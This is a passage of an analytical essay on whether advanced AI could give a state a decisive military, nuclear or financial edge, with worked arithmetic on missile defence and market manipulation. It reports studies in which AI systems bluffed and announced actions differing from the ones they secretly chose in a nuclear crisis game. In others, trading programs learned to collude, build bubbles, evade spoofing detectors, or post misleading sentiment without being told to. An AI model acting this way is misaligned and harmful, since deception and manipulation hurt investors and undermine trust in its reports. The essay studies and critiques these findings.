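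Logistics gets less attention than drones but may offer more room for improvement. At most two in ten people in the military face combat, according to a Wall Street Journal report in The Decoder, and most of the others do jobs such as intelligence, planning and supply. A model could compare routes, predict which parts will fail and rewrite a delivery plan after an attack on a bridge. But its plans would still depend on accurate stock records and on trucks to deliver the fuel. The same report says much of the available training data is outdated or unclear.

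People also have to change how they work. Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. An AI might produce plans much faster than brigades can learn to use them, which would make a sudden victory less likely.

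### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

The gains described so far might help a state win a war against a weaker country. A decisive strategic advantage is much harder to achieve, because it has to last and hold against every rival. Patell and Guest (2026) say in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that an advantage is relative, so a state might not gain one if its technology spread gradually to rivals. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the state would have to disable all other nuclear arsenals at the same time.

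In practice this means five conditions:

1. The AI makes possible weapons or defences that work against the strongest rivals.
2. The state builds and deploys them before rivals can copy or counter them.
3. Together they leave every nuclear rival unable to do unacceptable damage in return.
4. The state's leaders are confident enough of this to attack, or rivals believe it enough to give in.
5. The state can then stop anyone from rebuilding a force that could threaten it.

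The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a nuclear state can lose almost every battle and still destroy cities. Its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack, depends on weapons that survive and on leaders or systems able to launch them.

### Finding nuclear forces

Mobile missile launchers and submarines are harder to destroy than missile silos because they move and hide. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might create a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, and might also find every mobile launcher. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* notes that a state able to find mobile launchers might destroy them with conventional precision weapons, without using nuclear weapons first.

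An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. At that rate, the decade to 2040 would bring a century's worth of ordinary progress. Navies plan submarines for decades of service, so the newest American missile submarines might lose their concealment before the last of the class first went on patrol. The tenfold increase is an assumption, not a forecast, but the scenario shows how a force could become obsolete much faster than its owner could replace it.

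Better analysis cannot find a submarine if no sensor has picked up a trace of it. The attacker would have to place sensors across a huge area, keep them working and follow each submarine continuously, because a position that is several hours old is of little use. It would also need weapons close enough to strike all the submarines at about the same time. The defender could respond with quieter submarines, masking noise and decoys.

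Hacking might offer another way to prevent retaliation. In a summary of *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with the two security researchers, Luisa Rodriguez writes that a command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from AI-guided strikes, but the networks linking leaders to their weapons are not. According to the interview, some states have systems that can retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks. So an attacker who cut off the leaders might trigger the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

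### The arithmetic of a missile shield

Suppose 300 enemy warheads survive a first strike and the enemy launches them all. If a missile shield has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The table shows how this chance changes with a better shield or fewer warheads.

| Warheads launched | Chance of stopping each one | Chance of stopping all | Average number that get through |
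|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 5% | 3 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 97% | 0.03 |

To have a 95% chance of stopping all 300, the shield could fail only about once in 5,800 interceptions.

Deterrence looks strong in the first row but much weaker in the last. Destroying 90% of the surviving warheads before launch helps about as much as cutting the shield's failure rate by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI might do both. But the enemy could launch as soon as it detected the attack, and far more than 300 warheads might then be in flight. It could also add decoys, or use cruise missiles that the shield was not built to stop.

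The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Real interceptors share sensors and software, so one unfamiliar decoy might fool all of them. For example, a shield might stop every warhead in 99 attacks out of 100 and none in the other. Each warhead would still have a 99% chance of being stopped, but the chance of stopping all 300 would be 99% instead of 5%, and the chance of all 300 getting through would be 1%. Correlated failures can therefore make both perfect success and total failure more likely, and a leader could not tell from tests against single missiles which kind of shield they had.

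*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would seem worthwhile. If π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike itself, the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If I is ignored, a 5% chance of success requires a prize worth 19 times the damage, while a 74% chance requires one worth about a third of the damage.

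Most leaders would probably be more cautious than the formula implies, because losing even one city would be a catastrophe and nobody could know π precisely. Still, the formula shows that even an imperfect shield could tempt a reckless leader.

### The dispute over a decisive advantage

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then quickly build enough sensors, interceptors and missiles to make a disarming strike realistic, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress during the Cold War was slow enough for each side to protect its retaliatory forces before the other could destroy them, but that automated military research might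 leave the slower side no time to respond.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, have also described weapons that such research might produce. Amadori and colleagues draw on their paper for a list that includes new weapons of mass destruction and "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Such weapons would not necessarily give their owner control of the world. Patell and Guest say that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions, citing RAND work led by Mitre among other sources. They also report that Coates, in forthcoming work, thinks such an advantage unlikely even if only one state has powerful AI.

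Winter-Levy and Lalwani give the most concrete reasons for doubt. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5%, or 15 warheads from an arsenal of 300, could still do vast damage to the United States. They think most leaders would attack only if they were certain of success, and AI can't provide that certainty. A state can test a sensor against its own submarines and an interceptor against its own missiles, but it can't rehearse the whole attack on the real enemy.

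Supporters of a decisive advantage can reasonably reply that missile defences might stop the 15. The attacker doesn't need a perfect technology if several imperfect ones work together. But they all have to work on the same day, against an enemy with every reason to prepare surprises, and a failure in one may cause failures in the others. For example, if hackers disabled the enemy's communications too early, its submarines might go into hiding before the sensors located them.

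The supporters could also say that a state might get its way by threat, since a rival that believed it could no longer retaliate might give in without a fight. But to convince the rival, the state would have to reveal enough of its new weapons, and that would give the rival time and information to find a countermeasure.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, partly for ethical and political reasons. This is some evidence about how a democracy might behave, but weak evidence about what an AI makes possible, since the United States had few bombs in those years and a different government might have used them differently.

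The doubters seem right about the near future. AI can speed up design far more than it can speed up factories, sea trials and crew training, and a rival needs to keep only a small part of its arsenal safe. Their case is weaker if one state is many years ahead and robots do much of its manufacturing. Horowitz (2026) concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, so a state would be safer protecting those than trying to match every advance in AI.

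### Winning battles and winning wars

States fight for political aims, such as a change of government or control of territory, and they can win the fighting without achieving them. In 2003 the United States defeated Iraq's army within weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. The 13,000 strikes on Iran show that the United States could find and hit targets quickly, but not whether Iran's leaders then did what the United States wanted. A strike on a school may even work against the political aim by hardening the population's resolve and turning allies away.

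AI might also help the victor occupy a country. Occupation has traditionally taken many soldiers, but cheap drones and AI surveillance might let a much smaller force control a population. This would make some conquests more practical. But an occupier usually wants more than obedience, and it would still need local people to run hospitals, collect taxes and accept a new government.

Political aims also depend on judgement about threats, promises and compromise. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested this in a simulated nuclear crisis with three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced.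 The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player affected knew that this was an accident.

The models could bluff and reason about each other's beliefs, but threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Claude won every open-ended game against the other two models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Claude's play in open-ended games would therefore be a poor guide to how it would advise in a crisis with a time limit.

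Payne's 21 games are a small sample, and newer models may behave differently. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas real governments often prefer a compromise that leaves both sides a little dissatisfied. But Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, which suggests that the problem is not peculiar to his game.

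AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* replies that such simulations assume an unlikely political choice, in which a leader asks an AI whether to launch nuclear weapons or has already handed over the decision. This seems right about the final decision, but an AI could influence a leader earlier, through a staff officer's summary of what the enemy probably intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that faster warfare would leave less time to decide, and that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate their response. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this kind of automation.

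### Could fear of an advantage cause a war?

Even if AI can't give a country a decisive advantage, a rival government that believes it can might start a preventive war, attacking now to stop that country from becoming stronger later. Patell and Guest write that foreign governments might fear for their country's survival and accept the risk of nuclear escalation to stop an American project.

Suppose a government thinks a rival has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that an attack would certainly prevent it. On a simple calculation, attacking makes sense only if it would do the government less than a tenth of the harm it expects to suffer under the rival's domination. An all-out nuclear war would destroy nearly everything, so a 10% chance could not justify one. Limited sabotage of a data centre might do much less harm and could look worthwhile. The main danger may therefore be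 a small attack that both sides expect to keep small, but that grows when the victim retaliates.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, waiting is unsafe in a race to artificial general intelligence, unlike in a nuclear standoff where each side can retaliate, because the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser has no second strike. But the model assumes this total dominance, which is the claim in dispute. If the loser of the AI race keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, it can safely wait, and much of the pressure to strike first disappears.

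Zachary Burdette and colleagues, who have studied AI and war at RAND, think the risk is small. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes them as saying that "Decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology." The article argues in response that any risk above zero is cause for alarm. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low end of expert estimates of the risk of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

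Burdette and colleagues rightly argue that new technology alone rarely makes a government attack. The government must also believe that its rival is hostile, that time is running out and that an attack would work. Secrecy could strengthen the first two beliefs. After the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. An advance in AI may leave no such trace. A government might then miss a real breakthrough, or fear an imaginary one because a rival had bought many chips and stopped publishing its research.

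### Tests that could settle the question

To test whether the AI would help win an ordinary war, armies could run exercises in which similar teams fight the same opponent with and without it. Besides counting targets hit, the organisers would have to measure other results, such as how many civilians and friendly troops were struck by mistake and whether each team achieved the political aim it was given at the start. If teams with AI struck faster but achieved their aims no more often, the case that AI wins wars would look much weaker. The exercises would also have to include supply shortages, jamming and an opponent that changes tactics, which often make good plans fail.

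Judging whether such an AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent requires different evidence. A navy could ask its best AI-assisted analysts to track its own submarines for months without telling them the routes. A missile-defence agency could test its interceptors against large, unannounced salvos with unfamiliar decoys to see whether the interceptors fail one at a time or all at once. Researchers could also record how long a new weapon takes to go from an AI's first design to a working force. If submarines stayed hidden and new weapons still took many years to field, rivals would have time to protect their second-strike forces. Regular tracking of submarines, together with a shield that stopped whole salvos, would be strong evidence that an AI could overcome the deterrent.

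Governments would keep most of these results secret, so outsiders would have to look for indirect signs. Publishing the results could also be dangerous, since proof that a rival's submarines were vulnerable might encourage an attack. If nuclear states with good intelligence began building many more warheads, adding automatic launch systems or keeping more submarines at sea, they would probably have started to doubt that their weapons could survive a first strike.

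## Could such an AI manipulate markets for a state?

A government might profit from a powerful AI in markets well before it could win a war with one, because it could open accounts through brokers and start trading at once, without building factories, running sea trials or training crews. But banks and investment funds also adapt faster than an enemy army. They have used trading software for decades, and they will buy better AI as soon as someone sells it.

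### Forecasting, manipulation and economic attack

A state could use the AI to forecast prices better than other investors. Suppose a share costs $100 and the AI correctly predicts that the company's results next month will raise the price to $101. The state's own purchases also push the price up, an effect called price impact. If every 1,000 shares it buys raise the price by $0.01, the state can buy 100,000 shares before the price reaches $101. It pays $100.50 per share on average and has gained $50,000 once the results confirm the forecast.

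This is generally legal if the forecast rests on public information, and it moves the price towards what the share is worth. Competition limits the profit, because a second fund with an equally good AI would buy too, and the two would have to share the $50,000. If many investors had the same forecast, they would push the price to $101 almost immediately and leave very little profit for anyone.

Market manipulation means moving a price by deception or artificial trading. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes two common forms, both of which make prices less accurate. In a "pump and dump", the owner of a share makes false or exaggerated claims about it and sells once the price has risen. In "spoofing", a trader places orders intending to cancel them, so that others see supply or demand that isn't there.

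A state mounting an economic attack wants to do damage and might accept a loss to do it, so investigators who look for whoever profited could miss the attacker.

### A manipulation worked through

If no good news were on the way, a state would earn nothing by buying the same $100 share and reselling it with the same price impact. Buying 100,000 shares would move the price from $100 to $101, and the state would pay $100.50 per share on average. Selling them all would move the price back to $100, and the state would receive $100.50 per share on average.

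The result changes if the market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Suppose they see the rise and buy 50,000 shares before the state sells, lifting the price from $101 to $101.50. The state then sells its 100,000 shares as the price falls from $101.50 to $100.50, receiving an average of $101. That is 50 cents a share more than it paid, for a profit of $50,000.

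The followers paid $101.25 on average. If they give up and sell, the price falls from $100.50 to $100 and they receive $100.25 on average. They lose $50,000, exactly what the state gained.

The profit in this example equals the price impact per share, multiplied by the number of shares the state trades and by the number its followers buy (0.00001 × 100,000 × 50,000). If a bigger rise attracts more followers, doubling the state's purchase would more than double its profit, which favours a manipulator with a lot of money.

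A rival fund that recognises the pattern can take away the state's profit by selling at the top before the state does. The table shows the effect, ignoring trading costs. The state's average purchase price is $100.50 in every case.

| Other people's trades before the state sells | Price when the state starts to sell | State's average sale price | State's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $101.00 | $100.50 | $0 |
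| Followers buy 50,000 | $101.50 | $101.00 | $50,000 |
| Followers buy 50,000, rivals sell 25,000 | $101.25 | $100.75 | $25,000 |
| Followers buy 50,000, rivals sell 50,000 | $101.00 | $100.50 | $0 |
| Followers buy 50,000, rivals sell 75,000 | $100.75 | $100.25 | −$25,000 |

Trading costs reduce the profit further. The state trades 200,000 shares in total, so a cost of 5 cents a share would total $10,000. Followers would then have to buy at least 10,000 shares for the state to break even. Part of the price rise from a large purchase may also fade by itself, and a fade of 50 cents would remove the whole profit.

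To make money this way, a manipulator must predict or attract followers and sell before its rivals do. A capable AI might help with both, and researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would collude without being instructed to. Their main simulation has two speculators who know an asset's true value. They trade with noise traders, who buy and sell at random; investors who respond to the price but know nothing about the asset's value; and a market maker, who sets the price and takes the other side of any remaining orders.

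If both speculators trade heavily on what they know, their orders move the price against them. They would earn more if they colluded to trade less, but each would then be tempted to cheat by trading more.

The speculators were programs that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chose among 15 order sizes. The programs chose mostly at random at first and later picked whichever order had the best score. They could not message each other. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and continued each one until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

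When there was little noise trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would have. This was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. Each program traded cautiously as long as the last price looked normal. If the price had moved too far, both traded heavily in the next period. This punishment cut their profits, and the threat of it kept them cautious.

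Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. That program earned more at first, but both programs then traded heavily and earned less than usual. Second, the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, and the collusion disappeared. These results make it hard to dismiss the extra profit as an accident of the set-up.

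With a lot of noise trading, the programs also made extra profits, but for a different reason. A heavy order sometimes lost a great deal because the random trades happened to go against it. The program gave that order a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed too low. It kept repeating orders that had been lucky, so their inflated scores were corrected. Both programs became too cautious as a result, which happened to raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade heavily, the other did not punish it.

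Collusion was weakest with a moderate amount of noise. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's summary of this research, says that the programs did not collude at that noise level, while the paper reports a weaker form of collusion. In the low-noise market, collusion also declined as the number of speculators rose from four to nine.

A more capable AI would probably lose some of the profit from bad learning. In the high-noise market, programs that gave less weight to each new result learned more accurately and colluded less. Price-triggered punishment seems more likely to persist, because it depends on noticing a rival's actions. A state fund that used such a program might share in a cartel's profits without sending any message an investigator could find. But an extra 10% on trading profits is far from enough to damage another country.

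### Building a bubble together

A later study from the same research group, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), examines behavior closer to manipulation. Its programs could plan ahead by working out how today's trades would affect tomorrow's opportunities. Their market also contained positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs, who trade against mistaken prices but had limited funds.

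The programs learned to buy heavily at the same time, attracting followers and creating a bubble, and then to sell together. They could also do the reverse and profit from an excessive fall. In the example Goldstein describes, the asset's true value rises first. The programs push the price above that value and then sell until the price falls back to it.

This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others, since rivals' sales can wipe out the profit, as in the worked example. If someone fails to buy at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing the defector. When positive-feedback trading was strong, the programs learned to overcome both problems with a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating.

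A single state with enough money would not face either problem, because it could control all the accounts. It would still face arbitrageurs, whose funds might be much larger in a real market than in Dou's study. The study therefore applies better to a small or neglected market than to a major currency market, where many well-funded traders look for mispricing.

A state might also influence the AI that other people trade with. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) simulated a market of language-model traders and changed the written instructions given to all of them. Encouraging the traders to "ride the bubble" made them much more willing to buy an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it, while other instructions made them less willing. A government with power over a widely used model could in principle influence real investors in the same way. But those investors use several companies' models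 and write many of their own instructions, so no single change would reach all of them.

Supervisors can make manipulation less profitable even when they don't catch it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program adapted to evade improving detectors and became less effective, because orders that look more honest also mislead people less. The same report describes a program built by Shearer and colleagues that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark although its only goal was profit.

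### A trading program that also posts

A manipulator that could persuade people to trade might not have to wait for followers. Byrd tested this with a trading program that could also post on a simulated social feed. The test replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund. The program traded about every 30 seconds and could hold up to 1,000 shares or bet against as many.

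At each turn, the program chose an order and a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model turned the mood into a post. Byrd gave the program only the goal of increasing the value of its portfolio, and the program had no information about what the mood setting did.

The victim was a second program that traded about once a minute. It read a sample of recent posts, used another model to judge whether their tone was positive or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the tone.

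Byrd first ran the two programs together without letting the trader post, then let it post. Posting raised the trader's average daily profit by about 50%, from roughly $530 to $800. Its profit rose for seven of the nine assets and fell for Google and Palantir. The victim's average loss grew by 14%.

These percentages make the effect look clearer than it is. The victim lost only about $2.50 a day more, while the trader gained about $270 a day more, so most of the extra money must have come from the replayed orders, whose original owners could not respond to the new prices. Results also varied greatly between runs, so part of the gain may have been luck.

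Byrd also measured the profits on the same hour of data that the trader had practised on. In an earlier test without the victim, the trader did far worse on new data, earning about $20 on average. Its profits from using posts might also be lower on new data.

The victim also could not learn, whereas a person who lost money by following an account would probably stop reading it. Byrd suggests replacing the victim with a program that can learn when to ignore the feed. Until someone does this, the experiment mainly shows that a program can discover a use for misleading posts without being told to mislead.

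The posts came from much weaker models than today's best, and some made little sense. In one, the author claimed to be betting on a fall while waiting for the price to rise. One of today's best models could write far more convincingly and run many accounts with different personalities. That would help a manipulator, but readers may become more suspicious as feeds fill with such posts.

### What simulations cannot show

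Goldstein argues that these experiments are more credible than laboratory studies of people, because a program does not know whether it is in an experiment. This is a good point about the program, but it does not show that the market in the experiments is realistic. Real markets contain many kinds of traders, who change their methods when they lose money, whereas every speculator in the main collusion experiments used the same learning method with the same settings.

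Dou and colleagues' programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, day and night, the shortest run would take almost eight months and the longest about 1,600 years. A state could train its program in a simulation first, but the program might learn to exploit the simulation rather than the market.

A frontier model would start with an advantage because its training data already describes how pump and dump schemes work. But it would trade against others who also use frontier models, and neither the collusion experiments nor Byrd's tested that situation. In slides on the same research, Goldstein (2026) says early theoretical work suggests that human traders may still have an advantage over algorithms in many cases, partly because they have information the algorithms lack.

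Data from real markets can't yet show whether a suspicious pattern came from AI because, as Goldstein explains, researchers do not know which traders use which algorithms.

None of these experiments includes a government, and a government would have advantages that the simulated traders did not.

### What a state adds

A state's most valuable advantage is probably knowledge of its own decisions. Suppose officials are about to announce sanctions that will cut the price of a foreign company's shares from $100 to $95. Before the announcement, they borrow 100,000 shares and sell them. If their trades move the price as much as in the manipulation example, they receive an average of $99.50 per share. After the announcement, they buy the shares back at an average of $95.50 and return them. They earn $400,000, eight times as much as in that example, without needing other traders to follow them.

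An official who knows about sanctions before they are announced doesn't need AI to see that the affected company's shares will fall. But AI could help find less obvious assets that would react, such as shares in a small supplier in a third country, and spread out the orders to attract less notice. This would make the profiteering larger and harder to detect, though most of the profit would still come from the secret information.

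Intelligence agencies can supply secrets about other countries too. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* imagines that China steals satellite data on harvests and trades on it before other investors know. AI could help by turning a huge number of images into a forecast. The forecast might be accurate, in which case the trade would move the price towards the right level and the wrong would lie in stealing the data.

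A state with skilled hackers can also cause the event it has bet on. An Atlantic Council paper describes a possible attack in which criminals or agents lock a bank's computers while their partners bet against the shares of regional banks. False reports of further failures could then persuade customers to withdraw their money. The attack doesn't depend on followers misreading a price, because the bank really would be in trouble. It also relies on finding and exploiting software flaws, the AI skill for which there is the best evidence.

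The last two advantages are large funds and a tolerance of losses. A private manipulator has to stop when the money runs out, but a large state can draw on taxes, reserves and state-owned banks. If a state only wanted to push the share in the worked example down by 1%, it could sell 100,000 shares it already owned. It would receive $50,000 less than they were worth at the starting price, which is far less than a missile costs.

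Attacking a whole economy would require much more. Trillions of dollars of currency change hands each day, and the target's central bank can trade against the attacker. Such an attack works best on a country already in difficulty. In 1992 private speculators helped force Britain to abandon a fixed exchange rate for the pound that the government was already struggling to defend. They did this without AI, which a state might mostly use to find similar weaknesses earlier.

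States also have more to lose than private traders. A government that damages another country's markets may damage its own exports and investments there. Brokers and exchanges keep records, so the target might trace the trades and freeze the attacker's assets. A state caught manipulating markets might also have to pay more to borrow. These risks would deter a state such as China, which trades with almost everyone, more than they would deter North Korea, which has little access to foreign markets.

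An AI therefore seems most dangerous in finance when a state combines it with secrets or sabotage. Competitors could gradually erode a state's profits from trading skill alone, but the state would still know its own decisions before other investors did, even if they bought better AI.

### The record of state financial attacks

North Korea is the clearest recorded case of a government using computers to steal money from abroad. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate that hackers linked to North Korea stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, the largest annual total so far. About $1.5 billion came from one exchange, Bybit. According to the Atlantic Council, North Korea uses such thefts to fund its weapons programmes.

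But the hackers made money by stealing assets, not by moving prices, and the figures do not show that AI played an important part. The case does show that a government will attack financial companies for money when it has the skill and little to fear from further sanctions. AI might let such a government attack more exchanges at once or sell what it stole at a better time.

The same article describes ransomware groups with links to the Kremlin, such as Conti, which have extorted hundreds of millions of dollars from Western companies since 2015. It also cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses from fraud that used AI. The extortion is not market manipulation, and the FBI's figure does not show how much of the fraud, if any, was state-backed.

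Researchers had considered attacks on markets before the latest AI models appeared. OODA Loop's *What You Need to Know About Technological and Economic Threats* summarises a RAND report on the weaknesses of the US financial system. RAND examined social media, AI and states' use of economic pressure, and its list of emerging threats includes attacks on the AI models that financial firms use. This list of possible threats is useful for deciding what to defend, but it is not evidence that a state has carried any of them out.

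An Atlantic Council paper claims that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions detected unusual trading by algorithms, which suggested "poisoning" attacks. Poisoning a model means feeding it false data so that it makes bad predictions. According to the paper, small changes to data and market signals distorted the firms' models, reduced confidence in them and created small opportunities for profit.

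The paper says the details remain confidential. It does not name the institutions, the attackers or the amount lost, so outsiders cannot check whether an attack caused the strange trades. A faulty data feed, or several trading programs reacting to each other, might also produce such trades. The paper treats the episode as proof that attacks on financial models are now "a form of financial warfare". Firms do have good reasons to keep real attacks secret, but the evidence given is too weak to support that conclusion.

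None of these accounts contains a confirmed case of a state using AI to manipulate a market, but this is only modest evidence that states are not doing it. The trades would look much like ordinary ones, victims might never notice, and a government that discovered a rival's operation might prefer to watch it in secret.

### Supervisors' fears of accidents and attacks

Financial supervisors have issued several warnings about AI, but most concern accidents. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the whole financial system, spoke to a parliamentary committee about AI in markets. Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank did not see AI as a threat to the whole system at the time. Hall named two possible risks, herding and closer links between important parts of the system, such as trading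 in British government bonds.

Herding means that many traders do the same thing at once. If their AI models learned from similar data, a fall in prices might cause them all to sell, which would push prices down further even if nobody intended it. Hall had already discussed in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*, whether AI could make the financial system less stable.

The Bank became more active in 2026. In April it rejected an accusation by members of parliament that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding, and was working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. In June its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said AI "could amplify volatility" when markets were under strain, according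 to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

Warnings about deliberate harm have mostly concerned hacking. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to a meeting that spring about Anthropic's Mythos model, where they discussed how attackers might use AI against banks' systems and how banks could prevent it. Digital Watch's *AI cyber capabilities raise risk of correlated financial system failures, IMF warns* reports that analysis associated with the International Monetary Fund warned in May that such attacks could make several institutions fail together, because they share software, cloud services and payment networks. Breeden's speech, *Agents of change* (2026), covers cyber risk as well as markets and payments.

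These warnings do not show that states are preparing to manipulate prices. The hackers that supervisors fear could be criminals, and they could do great damage without making any trades.

Still, a market that is prone to accidents is also easier to attack. In the worked example, the manipulator earned nothing until other investors followed the price. If thousands of funds used similar models, a state that learned what made those models sell could deliberately make many funds sell at once. It could test false signals on its own copy of a widely used model before using them in the market. Supervisors who persuaded funds to use more varied models would therefore reduce the risk of both accidents and attacks. Determining after a crash whether someone had caused it deliberately would be much harder for them than reducing these risks.

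### How to find out

Researchers could first improve the simulations by putting frontier models into a market with many different traders, letting the victims learn, and testing the results on days the models had not seen. One team would play a state, with advantages such as early notice of a policy or control of several news accounts. The researchers could add those advantages one at a time to measure how much of the profit came from them and how much from the AI. If the profit disappeared once the other traders could learn, the fear of manipulation by trading alone would look exaggerated. If it survived against well-funded rivals with equally good models, supervisors would have a strong reason to worry about large markets as well as small ones.

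Supervisors could get better evidence from real markets by requiring large traders to record which AI model produced each order, and then comparing groups of traders that used the same model. This would supply the data that Goldstein says researchers lack, but a hostile state could avoid the rule by trading through a company in another country.

Investigators could also look for unusual trades made before a government announced sanctions, tariffs or military action. A pattern of well-timed bets would suggest that officials were leaking or using secrets, whether or not AI helped them. Investigators would need the trading program's records, or a witness who had worked with it, to show that AI played a part.

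The institutions affected by the March 2025 episode could give their data to an independent group and publish its findings after a delay. The group would need to find the altered data, show that it had changed the models' trades, and trace it to whoever had altered it. If the group found altered data but couldn't trace it to anyone, that would confirm an attack but not show that a state was responsible.

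## What law applies when a government manipulates a market?

An investigator who traced suspicious trades to a government would still have to show that the government broke a law. Legislators wrote market-abuse law, which prohibits market manipulation and insider dealing, mainly to restrain private traders. They left governments considerable freedom, often for good reason, because central banks and finance ministries move prices as part of their ordinary work.

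### What a prosecutor has to prove

In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares and bonds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made Rule 10b-5 under it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or a currency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), or Market Abuse Regulation, covers most of the same ground in one law. The rules differ most in what a prosecutor or supervisor must prove about the trader's state of mind.

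| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a price or creates active trading | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Rule 10b-5 | Deception in connection with trading a security | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Intent to cause it |
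| Commodity Exchange Act, fraud | Deception in connection with futures, swaps or commodities | Recklessness is enough |
| Market Abuse Regulation, trades | Trades or orders that send misleading signals or fix an artificial price | None, though the trader can plead a legitimate reason |
| Market Abuse Regulation, false information | Spreading false or misleading information | The person knew, or ought to have known |

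Section 9(a)(2) closely fits the earlier worked example, in which a state bought shares to get others to buy. Under the U.S. Code, even real trades are illegal if the trader made them "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". A state that dumped shares only to hurt a company might not have that purpose, because it would want the lower price whether or not others sold too. Rule 10b-5 might not cover this either, since courts disagree about whether real trades can break it when the trader tells no lie.

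Individuals who wilfully break the Exchange Act face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $5 million, according to the law firm Rahman Ravelli. Investors who traded at a manipulated price can also sue, but only within a year of discovering the facts and within three years of the violation. A state's operation could easily stay secret for more than three years.

### When a program learned the conduct by itself

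Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, argues that securities law assumes that manipulators are people with recognisable bad intentions, but a self-taught program may reach its decisions in ways that even its programmers cannot explain. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises his argument. OODA Loop's *Herding, Hacks, and Hidden Bias* describes a Congressional Research Service report that raises the same concern and notes that trading bots have discovered, without human direction, tactics such as pumping up a price.

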